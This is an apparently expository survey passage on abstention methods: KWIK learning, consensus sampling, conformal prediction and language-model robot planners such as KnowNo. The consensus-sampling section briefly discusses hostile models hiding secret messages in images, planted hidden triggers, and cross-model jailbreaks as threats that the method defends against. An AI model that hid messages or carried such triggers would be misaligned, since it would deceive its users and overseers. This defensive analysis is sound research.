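A system that can ask for help gains information each time it abstains. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) built a theory of learning called KWIK on this exchange in *Knows What It Knows*. An adversary picks the true rule from a known family and then presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either answers or says "don't know", and it observes the true output only when it says "don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ, all its answers over the whole run must be within ε of the truth. The number of "don't know" replies must stay below a fixed limit.

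For a finite family H without noise, the learner returns "don't know" at most |H| − 1 times. It does so only when the remaining candidates disagree, and the true output then eliminates at least one of them. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one customer starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner doesn't know who either person is. With ten regular customers there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner needs at most 89 "don't know" replies to learn to predict every evening correctly, although 1,024 different groups could turn up.

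For a linear function of d variables without noise, the limit is d, which follows from the same adding and subtracting that the parser uses. Li and colleagues compare this with an agent that acts on its best guess. In their small road network, the agent first takes a route that costs 13. It then estimates that another route costs 14, when it actually costs 12. Because it never tries that route, it never corrects the estimate.

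For some families of rules, a learner that must never be wrong may have to reply "don't know" very often. One example is the family of rules requiring that several yes-or-no conditions, chosen from n possible conditions, all hold. A learner that is allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes before it finds the rule, while one that must never be wrong may reply "don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times, which is about a million for 40 conditions.

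### When the true rule is missing

The parser's guarantee and the KWIK guarantee both hold however the inputs change, but they fail if the true rule is not among the candidates. Li and colleagues give an example in which the task is to predict a number y from a number x. The first two examples are x = 2 with y = 2, and x = 8 with y = 4. The only straight line that fits both is y = (x + 4)/3, but the true rule is y = |x − 4|, the distance between x and 4, which also fits.

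A learner that considers only straight lines has one candidate left, so the unanimity requirement is always met. It answers every input from then on and is wrong on all of them except 2 and 8. At x = 1 it answers 5/3, when the right answer is 3. In the KWIK setting it would never get evidence of the error, because it receives the true output only after it outputs "don't know".

Adding the distance rules to the family corrects this, but at first the learner can answer only at 2 and 8, the two inputs it has already seen, because the line and the distance rule agree nowhere else. After one "don't know" at x = 1, the learner can rule out the line and answer everywhere again. A learner that combines several families may need as many "don't know" replies as the sum of the families' separate limits, plus one for each family after the first.

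Enlarging the family can never expand the agreement region for the same training data, because every mapping that was consistent before is still consistent. In the Ohio example, all four original mappings translate "Ohio" alone as OH. If words can also subtract predicates, another mapping fits the training data. It gives "Ohio" the predicates OH and city, gives "Iowa" IA and city, lets "area" add area and subtract city, and gives the other words nothing. The parser must now answer "don't know" for "Ohio" alone, though it can still translate "area of Ohio".

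On GeoQuery, the larger family was still the better choice. One predicate appeared in every query except those with a proper noun, and a mapping can represent this pattern if proper nouns subtract the predicate. Allowing for errors in the training data also means the parser answers fewer questions. If someone may have altered up to ten predicates, the parser must consider every mapping that fits the data with ten or fewer changes.

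*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) describes a method for images in which an explicit parameter, L, sets the size of the family. The candidates are all versions of a network's final layer whose class margins change by at most L per unit of distance between images, measured in the network's internal representation. A margin is the lead of one class's score over the others. If a labelled picture of a cat has margin m, every candidate must also label as "cat" any image closer to it than m/L. Doubling L admits more candidates and halves that distance. Khosravani notes that the method certifies that the candidates agree, and that correctness requires further conditions.

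Often nobody can list a family of models that is sure to include the true one. Li and colleagues left that case as an open problem. In *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Szita and Szepesvári studied families that contain only an approximation to the truth and found that learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems. Proposals to detect ambiguity in an AI system's goal face the same difficulty, since a list of candidate goals may omit the intended one.

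Language models can all agree on an answer and still be wrong. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers answer the same questions independently and counted how often all four gave the same wrong answer. This happened on none of 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, on 3% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, and on 14% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. The MMLU-Pro figure is partly due to the multiple-choice format, which limits the number of different wrong answers the models can give.

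Those percentages are shares of all questions, so the error rate among unanimous answers is higher. On MMLU-Pro, the panel's most common answer was right 46% of the time, so the panel was both unanimous and right on at most 46% of questions. At least 23% of its unanimous answers must therefore have been wrong.

Challenging a consensus may help expose such errors. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes panels of language models that reach agreement on medical questions over several rounds. When the panels received counter-evidence, 14.0–26.5% of the wrong agreements flipped, compared with 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. A flip is therefore a useful warning, but roughly three quarters or more of the wrong agreements did not flip.

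### Consensus sampling

Two parsers can produce the same query, but two image generators will almost never produce the same image. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend agreement to such outputs by comparing the probabilities that several models assign to one output. They also replace the assumption that one candidate is always right with a weaker one, that several of the models are rarely unsafe, and the user does not have to know which ones. They are mainly concerned with harm that people cannot detect by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an image.

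The user has k models and chooses two numbers. The first, s, is how many of the models the user assumes to be safe. The second, R, is the maximum number of attempts. Each attempt has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and sample an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models assigns to y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

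If R attempts pass without an acceptance, the algorithm abstains.

If s = 2 and three models assign an output the probabilities 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, the two smallest average 0.009 and all three average 0.010, so the algorithm accepts the output with probability 0.009/0.010, or 90%. If a hostile model instead assigns probability 0.5 to an image containing a hidden message, and the other two assign it one in a million, the algorithm accepts the image with a probability of about six in a million.

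Kalai and colleagues proved that for any set of unsafe outputs,

probability of an unsafe output ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

where a model's risk is its own probability of producing an unsafe output. The proof is short. In a single attempt, the chance of sampling y is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average and leaves the average of the s smallest. This cannot exceed the average over any s models, including the s safest. Adding up over the unsafe outputs and over R attempts gives the bound. It holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs, so the user does not need to define the set.

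Raising R, the number of attempts allowed, makes the algorithm answer more often but loosens the bound on its risk. The algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that one attempt succeeds and depends on how much the models' probabilities overlap. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the probability of abstaining is at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for R = 10 and just under 1% for R = 44. If the safe models have a risk of one in a million, the bound at R = 44 is 44 in a million.

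Lowering s makes the algorithm more cautious. With s = k it accepts every sample, so it returns the output of a random model. With s = 1 the acceptance probability depends only on the smallest number, so one hostile model can force the algorithm to abstain every time.

In a small experiment, Kalai and colleagues used three image sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no unsafe images in 30 trials at any setting. It abstained in 37% of the trials with R = 1 and in none with R = 4. The two safe sources were the same model and so overlapped completely, which favoured the method.

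Independently trained models may overlap very little, especially on long outputs, where small differences in style accumulate. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the frequent abstentions and proposes a variant that always returns an output. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) applies the overlap test one token (a fragment of text) at a time, and one of its rules abstains when two models share no possible next token. Models overlap more easily when there are few possible outputs, as in a yes-or-no decision.

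The method fails when the models share a weakness, as a panel of language models does. An attacker would have to plant the same hidden trigger in more than k − s of the models. But some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, work on many models at once, so the algorithm could accept an unsafe output because the models agree on it.

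## Conformal label sets and errors among single-label sets

The question parser and consensus sampling both compare several candidate models. Conformal prediction needs only one model and a calibration set, but an agent that acts only on single-label sets can have an error rate much higher than the chosen error level when it acts.

### Building the sets

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which splits the labelled data into a part for training the model and a calibration set. Suppose that the calibration set has N examples and that the user accepts an error level ε (the α of the opening section). The procedure has three steps:

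1. Score each calibration example as 1 minus the probability the model gives to its right label.
2. Sort the N scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at rank k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new input, compute the same kind of score for every possible label, and keep each label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With N = 99 and ε = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, a label stays in the set whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 0.15. A robot whose model gives the plastic bowl 0.7 and the metal bowl 0.3 keeps both labels and asks. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, only the plastic bowl stays in the set, and the robot acts.

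If k is larger than N, no score has that rank, so the procedure keeps every label. Excluding any label therefore requires at least 9 calibration examples at an error level of 10%, and at least 99 at 1%.

The training examples cannot also serve as calibration examples. A model usually fits the data it learned from better than new data, so the calibration scores would be too low and the sets would miss the right label too often. Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both training and calibration, but it has to retrain the model for every candidate label of every new input.

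The guarantee also holds for any other score fixed before calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the score the most important choice in practice, because a bad one produces large sets.

### Why the right label usually stays

If the new input's right label were known, its score could be ranked with the other N. The same fixed function produces all N + 1 scores, and under exchangeability every ordering of the N + 1 examples is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest.

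The right label is in the set if its score is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score. That happens exactly when the new score ranks k-th or lower among all N + 1. Therefore

P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k / (N + 1) ≥ 1 − ε

With 99 calibration examples, the probability is 90/100. Ties can only raise it. Without ties, the rounding in step 2 adds less than 1/(N + 1) to the probability.

The proof does not use the scores of the wrong labels, which determine whether a set contains only one label. A user therefore cannot infer from set coverage alone how often the robot will act, or how often it will be right when it does.

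### Three meanings of 90%

The 90% in the proof is an average over calibration sets as well as new inputs. If many teams each calibrated the same model on their own 99 examples and then tested it on one new input, about 90% of the teams would find the right label in their label set.

A user normally has one calibration set and keeps it. If the examples are independent draws from one source and there are no ties, the true set coverage follows a Beta(k, N + 1 − k) distribution across random calibration sets. For N = 99 and ε = 0.1, this is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets lead to a true set coverage below 90%, and about 6% lead to one below 85%. With 9,999 examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points.

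The user can allow for this by choosing a higher rank. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, uses the Beta distribution to find the lowest rank at which true coverage reaches the target with probability 1 − δ. For 99 examples, a 90% target and δ = 0.1, that is the 94th smallest score, which reduces the chance that coverage falls below the target from 46% to about 6%. With fewer than 22 examples, no rank is high enough for the same target and δ.

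In Zwart's simulations with 100 calibration examples, coverage over the next 100 inputs fell below 90% in 41% of runs with the ordinary rank and in 9.6% with the corrected rank. This kind of guarantee is specific to split conformal prediction with independent draws. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that full conformal prediction cannot provide it for every score.

A user might also want 90% coverage for each kind of input, since coverage can average 90% and still be much lower on hard inputs. No method can usefully guarantee this at every single input when inputs vary continuously, so that the same one practically never occurs twice. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a method with this guarantee for all possible data sources must include any given label, however absurd, at any given input with probability at least 1 − ε (here 90%). It would be just as informative to ignore the input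 and return the full list of labels 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

The proof uses a small change to the data source. For any input x and any label y, suppose that x now occurs with a tiny probability and that its right label is then always y. If that probability is small enough, the calibration data will almost certainly look the same as before, so the method will treat x almost exactly as before. But the promise now requires the set for x to include y at least 90% of the time, so the set must have included y about that often before the change.

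A developer can achieve coverage within a few groups by defining the groups in advance, for example scenes with one matching object and scenes with several, and computing a separate threshold from each group's calibration examples. The groups can also be labels, so that the sets contain the right label 90% of the time when it is "plastic bowl" and 90% of the time when it is "metal bowl". Each group needs enough calibration examples of its own.

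### Errors among singletons

Suppose the robot receives 1,000 instructions, each with two possible labels, and ε = 0.1. The procedure returns both labels for 600 instructions, one label for 400, and no empty sets. Its sets leave out the right label 100 times, which the error level permits.

A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so all 100 misses are among the 400 single-label sets. The robot fetches the wrong bowl in 25% of the cases where it acts without help, even though the guarantee of 90% set coverage holds.

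Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the general formula for two labels. An empty set always misses and a two-label set never does, so if u is the unaided error rate on singletons,

ε = P(empty) × 1 + P(singleton) × u + P(both labels) × 0

and therefore

u = (ε − P(empty)) / P(singleton)

Here ε is the actual miss rate. In the example, u = (0.1 − 0) / 0.4 = 0.25. If 50 of the 600 two-label sets had been empty instead, they would have accounted for 50 of the 100 misses, and u would have been 0.125.

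If every set is a singleton, u equals ε. If no sets are empty, u rises with the share of sets that contain both labels, because the same number of misses is divided among fewer singletons. A 25% error rate on singletons is a sign of a weak model, since these are the inputs on which it was most confident.

The user can estimate u without knowing the right labels for the new inputs. If n inputs produce e empty sets and s singletons, the estimate is (nε − e)/s. The same calculation works within an observable group, such as female patients. It does not work separately for each right label, because the user cannot tell which label an empty set should have contained.

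The formula is exact for a version of conformal prediction that breaks ties at random and learns each right label before the next input arrives. With a single calibration set, the true rate of misses can exceed ε. To keep it at or below ε with probability 1 − δ, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues run the split method at the stricter level

ε − √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

With N = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, the stricter level is 6.6%. The unaided error rate is then at most (ε − P(empty)) / P(singleton), where P(empty) and P(singleton) are the shares of empty and single-label sets under the stricter rule. The published bound has the stricter level in the numerator, but the derivation seems to support only ε. With 99 examples, the correction exceeds 0.1, leaving no usable level, whereas the exact Beta calculation still allows the 94th score.

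When there are more than two labels, a set with several labels can also miss the correct one, so the formula gives only an upper limit on u. A chatbot with 12 intents and the same shares of set sizes might have an unaided error rate of up to 25%, depending on how many misses occur in its larger sets.

Lowering ε does not reduce u in proportion, because it also turns some single-label sets into two-label sets. Raising ε eventually produces empty sets. Each label has a p-value of (1 + k)/(N + 1), where k is the number of calibration scores at least as high as the label's own, and the set contains the labels whose p-values are above ε. If the plastic bowl has a p-value of 0.30 and the metal bowl 0.04, the set contains both at ε = 0.02, only the plastic bowl at ε = 0.1, and neither at ε = 0.4.

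As a result, some answer rates cannot be achieved. On a data set of 1,055 chemicals, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues used a simple model that compares each chemical with its nearest neighbour. At most about 40% of the sets were singletons, whatever the error level. Sometimes two error levels gave the same answer rate but different error rates, and the lower error level was then the better choice.

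Calibration determines which inputs get singletons, so the developer cannot treat singletons as a group and calibrate on them separately. The developer could instead define a group in advance, such as inputs where the model's top probability exceeds 0.8, and calibrate within it. The new sets would have 90% coverage in that group, but some might contain two labels, and the robot would again be choosing singletons from among them.

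### Auditing a fixed rule

Even with the same model and the same set coverage, two rules can behave differently. In this invented example, the model's probabilities are accurate, and each rule has its own pair of thresholds for the two labels:

| Model's probability for "metal" | Inputs | Right label is "plastic" | Right label is "metal" | Set under rule A | Set under rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
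| 0.1 | 500 | 450 | 50 | plastic | both |
| 0.5 | 250 | 125 | 125 | both | both |
| 0.8 | 250 | 50 | 200 | both | metal |

Each rule produces label sets that omit the correct label for 50 of the 1,000 inputs, so both have 95% set coverage. The robot acts on 500 inputs under rule A and is wrong on 10% of them, while under rule B it acts on 250 and is wrong on 20%.

Rules with very different coverage can also lead to identical behaviour. The earlier robot, with its 600 two-label sets, might use a rule that keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3. Raising that cut-off to 0.7 would empty all 600 two-label sets and leave the singletons unchanged. If the robot asks for help whenever it lacks a singleton, it would still ask about the same 600 instructions and make the same 100 errors, although its set coverage would drop from 90% to 30%.

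Zwart therefore recommends recording a table for each rule. With two labels, the table has eight cells, because a set can contain the first label, the second, both or neither, and either label can be the right one. Adding up the relevant cells gives the set coverage and the shares of inputs that the system acts on, defers and gets wrong.

Filling in the table requires a separate audit sample of labelled examples that were not used in training or calibration. The calibration examples cannot serve this purpose because, with N = 99, k = 90 and no ties, exactly 90 of the 99 have their right label in the set, whatever the true coverage is.

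In an audit sample, the number of errors among single-label sets follows a binomial distribution, as in Selection with Guaranteed Risk. If 20 of 400 audited single-label sets are wrong, the user can say with 95% confidence that the unaided error rate is below about 7%. The bound applies only to a rule chosen before the audit, and a distribution shift like the one during COVID-19 would make it out of date.

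Zwart audited classifiers on Tox21, a collection of tests of whether molecules are active in biological assays. The models were standard decision-tree classifiers that Zwart deliberately left untuned. Each label had its own threshold, with the small-sample correction and a 90% target. Here are the results for one assay of cellular stress and one of a hormone receptor, calculated from the published audit rates:

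| | Stress assay (SR-MMP) | Receptor assay (NR-AR) |
|---|---|---|
| Set coverage | 92% | 94% |
| Singletons | 77% | 16% |
| Sets with both labels | 23% | 84% |
| Unaided error rate on singletons | 10.5% | 38% |

The receptor assay had slightly higher set coverage, but its unaided error rate was more than three times as high. This comparison shows that set coverage is a poor guide to errors on singletons, although it does not isolate the effect of the conformal rule because the two tasks differ.

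The difference is larger when the singletons are divided by label. In the receptor assay, singletons containing "inactive" were wrong about 1% of the time, while those containing "active" were wrong about 68% of the time. Coverage for each label separately does not prevent this. The sets contained the right label for more than 90% of the inactive molecules and more than 90% of the active ones. But only about 5% of the molecules were active, so the small share of inactive molecules wrongly given the singleton "active" outnumbered the active molecules correctly given it.

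Only about 2% of the molecules with two-label sets in the receptor assay were active, so answering "inactive" for all of them would have been wrong far less often than the singletons were. A system that acted on singletons and deferred the rest would have sent the easier cases to a person. That could still be sensible if missing an active molecule is much worse than a false alarm. Zwart applies Chow's comparison of losses to each type of set, which requires knowing how often each label is right within that type. For larger sets, *CATWAY* instead compares the worst-case loss of each action over the labels in the set.

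Across all twelve assays, the small-sample correction reduced the share of single-label sets from 52% to 40%. In return, coverage fell short of its target in 7% of cases instead of 31%.

### Making singletons more common

A robot that asks too often might benefit from a score designed to produce more singletons. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* starts from the goal of minimising

P(more than one label) + λ × (average number of labels)

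while keeping the required set coverage. The number λ determines how much the size of a set matters once it has more than one label.

To turn this into a score, we rank the labels of an input by probability. A set with the top j labels has a penalty of λj, plus 1 if j is greater than 1. We then multiply the set's total probability by a weight and subtract the penalty, and the best set is the one with the highest result. As the weight rises, the best set includes more labels. A label's score is the weight at which it enters the best set, and the usual split conformal steps then set the threshold.

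If three labels have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and λ = 0.1, including the top label adds a penalty of 0.1 for 0.6 of probability, a ratio of about 0.17. Adding only the second label would add a penalty of 1.1 for 0.3 of probability, a ratio of about 3.7. Adding both remaining labels adds 1.2 for 0.4, a ratio of 3, so the set jumps from one label to three. The method produces fewer multi-label sets but makes some of them larger.

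The trade was favourable for an image classifier, ResNet152, on ImageNet at 95% set coverage. Singletons made up 63.0% of sets, up from 53.4% with the ordinary probability score, while the average set grew from 2.27 labels to 2.48. For the language model Llama-3.1-8B on four-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, singletons rose from 32.5% of sets to 41.3%.

With λ = 0, the set is either the top label alone or the entire list. This is the same as answering only when the model's top probability exceeds a threshold, except that the calibration limits wrong answers as a share of all inputs rather than of the inputs answered. On ImageNet, 75.1% of the sets were singletons, but the average set had 249 labels, too many for a robot to practically read out to a user.

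In this version, the full list always contains the correct label, so every miss is a singleton. Dividing the miss rate by the share of singletons gives an unaided error rate of about 6.8% on ImageNet and 11% on MMLU, although set coverage was about 95% on both.

Producing more singletons changes only which inputs get a single label. The model's probabilities stay the same, so its answers do not become more accurate. With two labels, a fixed rate of misses and no empty sets, more singletons would lower the unaided error rate, because the same misses would be spread over more answers. With more than two labels, misses can move from larger sets to singletons, so the rate may not fall.

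Suppose the ordinary score gives 534 singletons per 1,000 inputs, 16 of them wrong, and another 34 misses among larger sets. Suppose the new score gives 630 singletons, 38 of them wrong, and 12 misses elsewhere. Set coverage is 95% with both scores, but the unaided error rate doubles from 3% to 6%. The robot would ask fewer questions and fetch the wrong object more often. An audit of the singletons would reveal the increase even though set coverage is unchanged.

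## KnowNo, a robot that asks when an instruction has several readings

Ren and colleagues built KnowNo for robots like the one with two bowls on the counter. It applies split conformal prediction to a language model's suggestions for what the robot should do next. Its guarantee covers all completed tasks, including those completed with a person's help, so the robot's error rate when it acts alone remains unknown.

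### From a request to a short list

Suppose someone says "Put the Coke in the drawer please" to a robot at a kitchen counter with two drawers. KnowNo handles the request in five steps:

1. The language model reads a description of the scene, the request and a few worked examples from other scenes. It then proposes four different next steps, such as putting the Coke in the top drawer.
2. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the five.
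3. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct. The probability it gives to each letter becomes that option's score.
4. The system keeps every option whose score reaches a cut-off fixed in advance.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option or halts the robot if the right one is missing.

The multiple-choice format avoids a bias against long sentences, which get low probabilities because they contain more words. Ren and colleagues also tried scoring whole sentences. In a simulated task with vague quantities such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help every time with this method, compared with 79% of the time with multiple-choice letters.

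The cut-off comes from 400 scenarios labelled with the correct next step. For single-step tasks, the labelling took about an hour and a half. Ren and colleagues used the stricter rank from the Beta calculation, with 99% confidence. For an 85% target, that rank is the 357th smallest of the 400 conformal scores, which gives an average set coverage of about 89%.

### From set coverage to completed tasks

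For a single step, the guarantee follows directly from set coverage. If people always answer correctly, the task fails only when the right option is missing from the set, so

P(task completed) = P(right option in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the error level the user accepts. This holds for at least 99% of possible calibration sets. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo as a way to limit the risk of failure when the robot cannot verify which reading the user means.

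Tasks with several steps need a different argument, because each action changes what the robot sees next. The steps within one task are therefore not independent draws. Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as one example and give it the lowest score that any of its correct steps received:

score of a task = min over steps t of (score of the correct option at step t)

Suppose the robot has three items to sort and the correct steps score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7. The task's score is the lowest of these, 0.4. A cut-off of 0.3 keeps all three correct steps in their sets, but a cut-off of 0.5 removes the second. The lowest score meets the cut-off exactly when every score does, so the robot can apply the same cut-off at each step without knowing what comes later. If whole tasks are exchangeable, all the correct steps in a task stay in their sets with probability at least 1 − ε.

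The calibration examples include only situations reached through correct actions, so a mistake could put the robot in a situation unlike any of them. The bound still holds, because the task counts as a failure once the robot makes a mistake, but it doesn't cover what the robot does afterward.

Longer tasks also tend to have lower minimum scores, because they have more correct steps that could score badly. This lowers the cut-off, so the sets grow and the robot asks more often.

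### When more than one action would do

Someone who asks for a bag of chips may be happy with any of three kinds. When several options are acceptable, KnowNo treats the one with the highest score as the correct label during calibration. The guarantee is then that the set contains this option with the chosen probability. In one example from the kitchen experiment, all three bags were acceptable and the set contained just one, so the robot could fetch it without asking. In tasks with several steps, the guarantee also requires the person to choose the highest-scoring acceptable option when asked, because the calibration examples followed those choices.

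Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, calibrated on the acceptable option with the lowest score, where KnowNo uses the highest. Suppose a user asks for a soda, and the model gives the Coke 0.7 and the Sprite 0.2. KnowNo's calibration would record 0.7, and theirs 0.2. Their cut-off therefore has to be low enough to keep every suitable option in most cases, which makes the robot less likely to guess at a preference the user has not stated. This is closer to acting only where all the readings agree, but the robot will ask some needless questions when the user does not mind which option it picks.

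### Sorting food and tidying a kitchen

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in 2023 with PaLM 2, a Google language model. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy food items onto two plates according to what a simulated person liked. The instructions gave only some of the person's preferences, so they might cover eggs and pears but not carrots. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored or threw away objects. Some of its instructions were clear, some left out a detail such as which drawer to use, and some could be dangerous if the robot misread them.

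| | Sorting food | Office kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success | 75% | 85% |
| Plan success (correct steps chosen) | 76% | 87% |
| Task success (steps also carried out) | 74% | 76% |
| Trials with a request for help | 92% | 67% |
| Plan success with no help allowed | 41% | 62% |

KnowNo met its planning target in both experiments. It asked for help less often than a simpler rule that adds options from most to least probable until their total probability passes a fixed level. When its plan success rate matched KnowNo's, the simpler rule asked for help in 81% of the kitchen cases and in every sorting trial.

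In a test without the physical robot, Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E. Plan success in the kitchen scenarios was still 87%, but the robot had to ask in 86% of cases.

### Errors when the robot acts alone

Without help, the kitchen robot planned correctly in 62% of cases, so people's answers account for about 25 percentage points of the 87%. A robot that asked about every instruction could reach 100% plan success if people always answered correctly. Plan success is therefore a poor measure of how reliable the robot's own decisions are.

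The published figures give only a range for the unaided error rate. In the kitchen trials, 13% of plans failed, and the robot acted without asking in 33% of cases. If all the failures occurred when the robot acted without asking, the unaided error rate would be 13/33, or 39%. If they all occurred when it asked, the rate would be zero. The KnowNo paper does not report the actual split in its main results or appendix. In the sorting trials, 24% of plans failed and only 8% of trials involved no help, so the unaided error rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

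These two kinds of failure have different consequences. When the robot asks and the right option is missing, the person can halt it, leaving the task unfinished. When the robot acts alone on the wrong option, the metal bowl may go into the microwave. KnowNo's guarantee counts each as one failure, whereas *CATWAY* takes into account how serious each mistake is.

An example from Ren and colleagues shows that KnowNo can produce a singleton even when a request is ambiguous. The counter held a Sprite, a Coke and a bag of chips, and the user asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer. KnowNo kept only the option of putting the Coke in the top drawer. The user did mean this, but the request fitted either drink and either drawer. Ren and colleagues attribute the singleton to the model's bias towards top drawers. In their scenarios, users who didn't specify a drawer were equally likely to mean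 either one, so a robot that always chose the top drawer would be wrong about half the time.

The robot may also fail to notice such an error. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) points out that a robot that cannot recognise its own failures cannot ask for help with them, and proposes a button that lets the user step in.

### What has to be true

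Ren and colleagues generated the calibration scenarios and the new scenarios from the same lists of objects, goals and phrasings, so both came from the same source, as the guarantee requires. For a robot in someone's home, they suggest collecting the calibration examples from the user, who would say what each request meant.

*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises KnowNo for relying on people to answer correctly without trying to make its questions easy to answer. When KnowNo asks for help in 67% of cases, a person who answers one question in twenty wrongly would lower the success rate by up to about 3 percentage points.

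The language model also needs an accurate description of the scene. If the camera system missed the metal bowl, the request to heat "the bowl" would look clear. In the sorting experiment, the object detector often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so Ren and colleagues never put such items in the same scene.

The robot also has to be able to do what it has chosen. The kitchen robot carried out about 86% of its chosen actions successfully, which explains most of the drop from 87% plan success to 76% task success. Yuan and colleagues account for this problem in the calibration. Their system samples several movements from the robot's controller, predicts the result of each, and has a vision-language model compare the results with the instruction. If several movements remain in the prediction set, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains,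 it asks the user to correct its movements and learns from the corrections. In ambiguous scenarios, they report a 30% improvement over earlier methods that did not calibrate the model.

### Introspective planning

Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, tried to make the model better at recognising ambiguity before the conformal step. They gave a language model 400 example tasks with the valid actions for each, and had it explain why those actions were valid. For a new request, the system retrieves the three most similar examples, and the model reasons about the request before scoring the options. For example, if there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter, it can reason that "the bowl" is ambiguous but only the plastic one is safe to heat, so the robot doesn't need to ask.

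Liang and colleagues also reran KnowNo on their own test sets and measured something close to the missing unaided error rate. Their "overstep rate" is the share of wrong or overconfident choices among the cases where the robot was certain. Because the definition includes overconfident choices, some of these may have matched what the user wanted, so the true error rate could be lower. Here are the results for GPT-4 on kitchen tasks with extra safety hazards, with a target of 85% for the two conformal methods:

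| | KnowNo | Introspective planning, conformal | Introspective planning, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with help | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Requests for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Requests for help on clear tasks | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Overstep rate | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |

KnowNo came very close to its target, but about a third of its confident choices were wrong or overconfident. It also asked for help on about half of the tasks that were already clear. On the other three combinations of model and test set, its overstep rates were 27.3%, 37.5% and 58.8%. These reruns used different models from the original experiments, so they do not show where the 2023 kitchen robot's rate fell between zero and 39%, but they make a rate near zero seem unlikely.

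Better reasoning reduced both kinds of mistake, but the conformal version still overstepped in about a fifth of its confident cases. In the direct version, the model lists the options it considers valid, without calibration or a guarantee. The direct version did better than the conformal one on nearly every measure.

The 85% target probably explains part of this gap. Even with a better model, the conformal cut-off drops the right option in about 11% of cases, given 400 examples and KnowNo's 99% confidence. A more accurate model mostly produces smaller sets, so some of the misses may become confident errors. The user could set a higher target, and introspective planning's overstep rate fell as the target rose in Liang and colleagues' tests, but the robot would ask more often.

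In a test of only safety-critical scenes, 64% of KnowNo's sets included an unsafe option, compared with 6% for direct introspective planning. On the broader benchmark, KnowNo was certain about an unsafe action in only 1% of cases. The robot would usually ask before doing something dangerous, but the person answering would often have to notice that an option was unsafe.

Liang and colleagues also tested KnowNo on 100 scenes with unfamiliar objects and instructions. It succeeded in 85% with GPT-4 and 80% with GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 result is below the target, but 100 scenes are too few to rule out chance.

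The KnowNo paper also tried a form of calibration that treats the complete set of valid options as the label, so that the guarantee would cover all of them. It found this version too cautious to be an improvement.

### Teams of robots and later planners

The minimum-score method also works for several robots. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024), the robots in a team choose actions in turn, each using its own language model and a record of the others' choices. A task for three robots over five rounds becomes one sequence of 15 decisions. The sequence's score is the lowest score of any correct decision in it, so the proof for a single robot also applies to the whole team.

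Taking turns also keeps the number of options in each multiple-choice question small. With 28 possible actions per robot, a central planner that chose for two robots at once would have 784 options, and for 15 robots about 5 × 10²¹. In a test with two robots, a 90% target and the small model Llama 3 8B, the robots taking turns asked for help 8% of the time, compared with 30% for a central planner using KnowNo's method. A central decision covers both robots, so part of that difference may come from how the requests are counted.

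In simulated household missions with up to 15 robots, the team planner used GPT-3.5 and succeeded 94.6% of the time, against a target of 90%. It asked for help with 4.4% of decisions, far below KnowNo's rate in the kitchen, but the two rates are hard to compare. A mission with 30 decisions would still average more than one request. The missions were also quite explicit, such as delivering the bread, apple and tomato to the table, so the robots were mostly uncertain about how to carry out the instruction.

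The team can also try a different order of turns before it asks a person. In two of five test scenarios, this reduced each set to a single option. But retrying until the sets are small could favour overconfident answers, and the guarantee seems to cover retries only if the calibration examples went through the same selection. The main success figures come from runs without retries.

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, reduce the number of questions by training the language model with the cut-off in mind. Besides the usual penalty for giving the right action a low probability, the training adds a second penalty:

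max(0, p − d), applied only if the right action is already in the set

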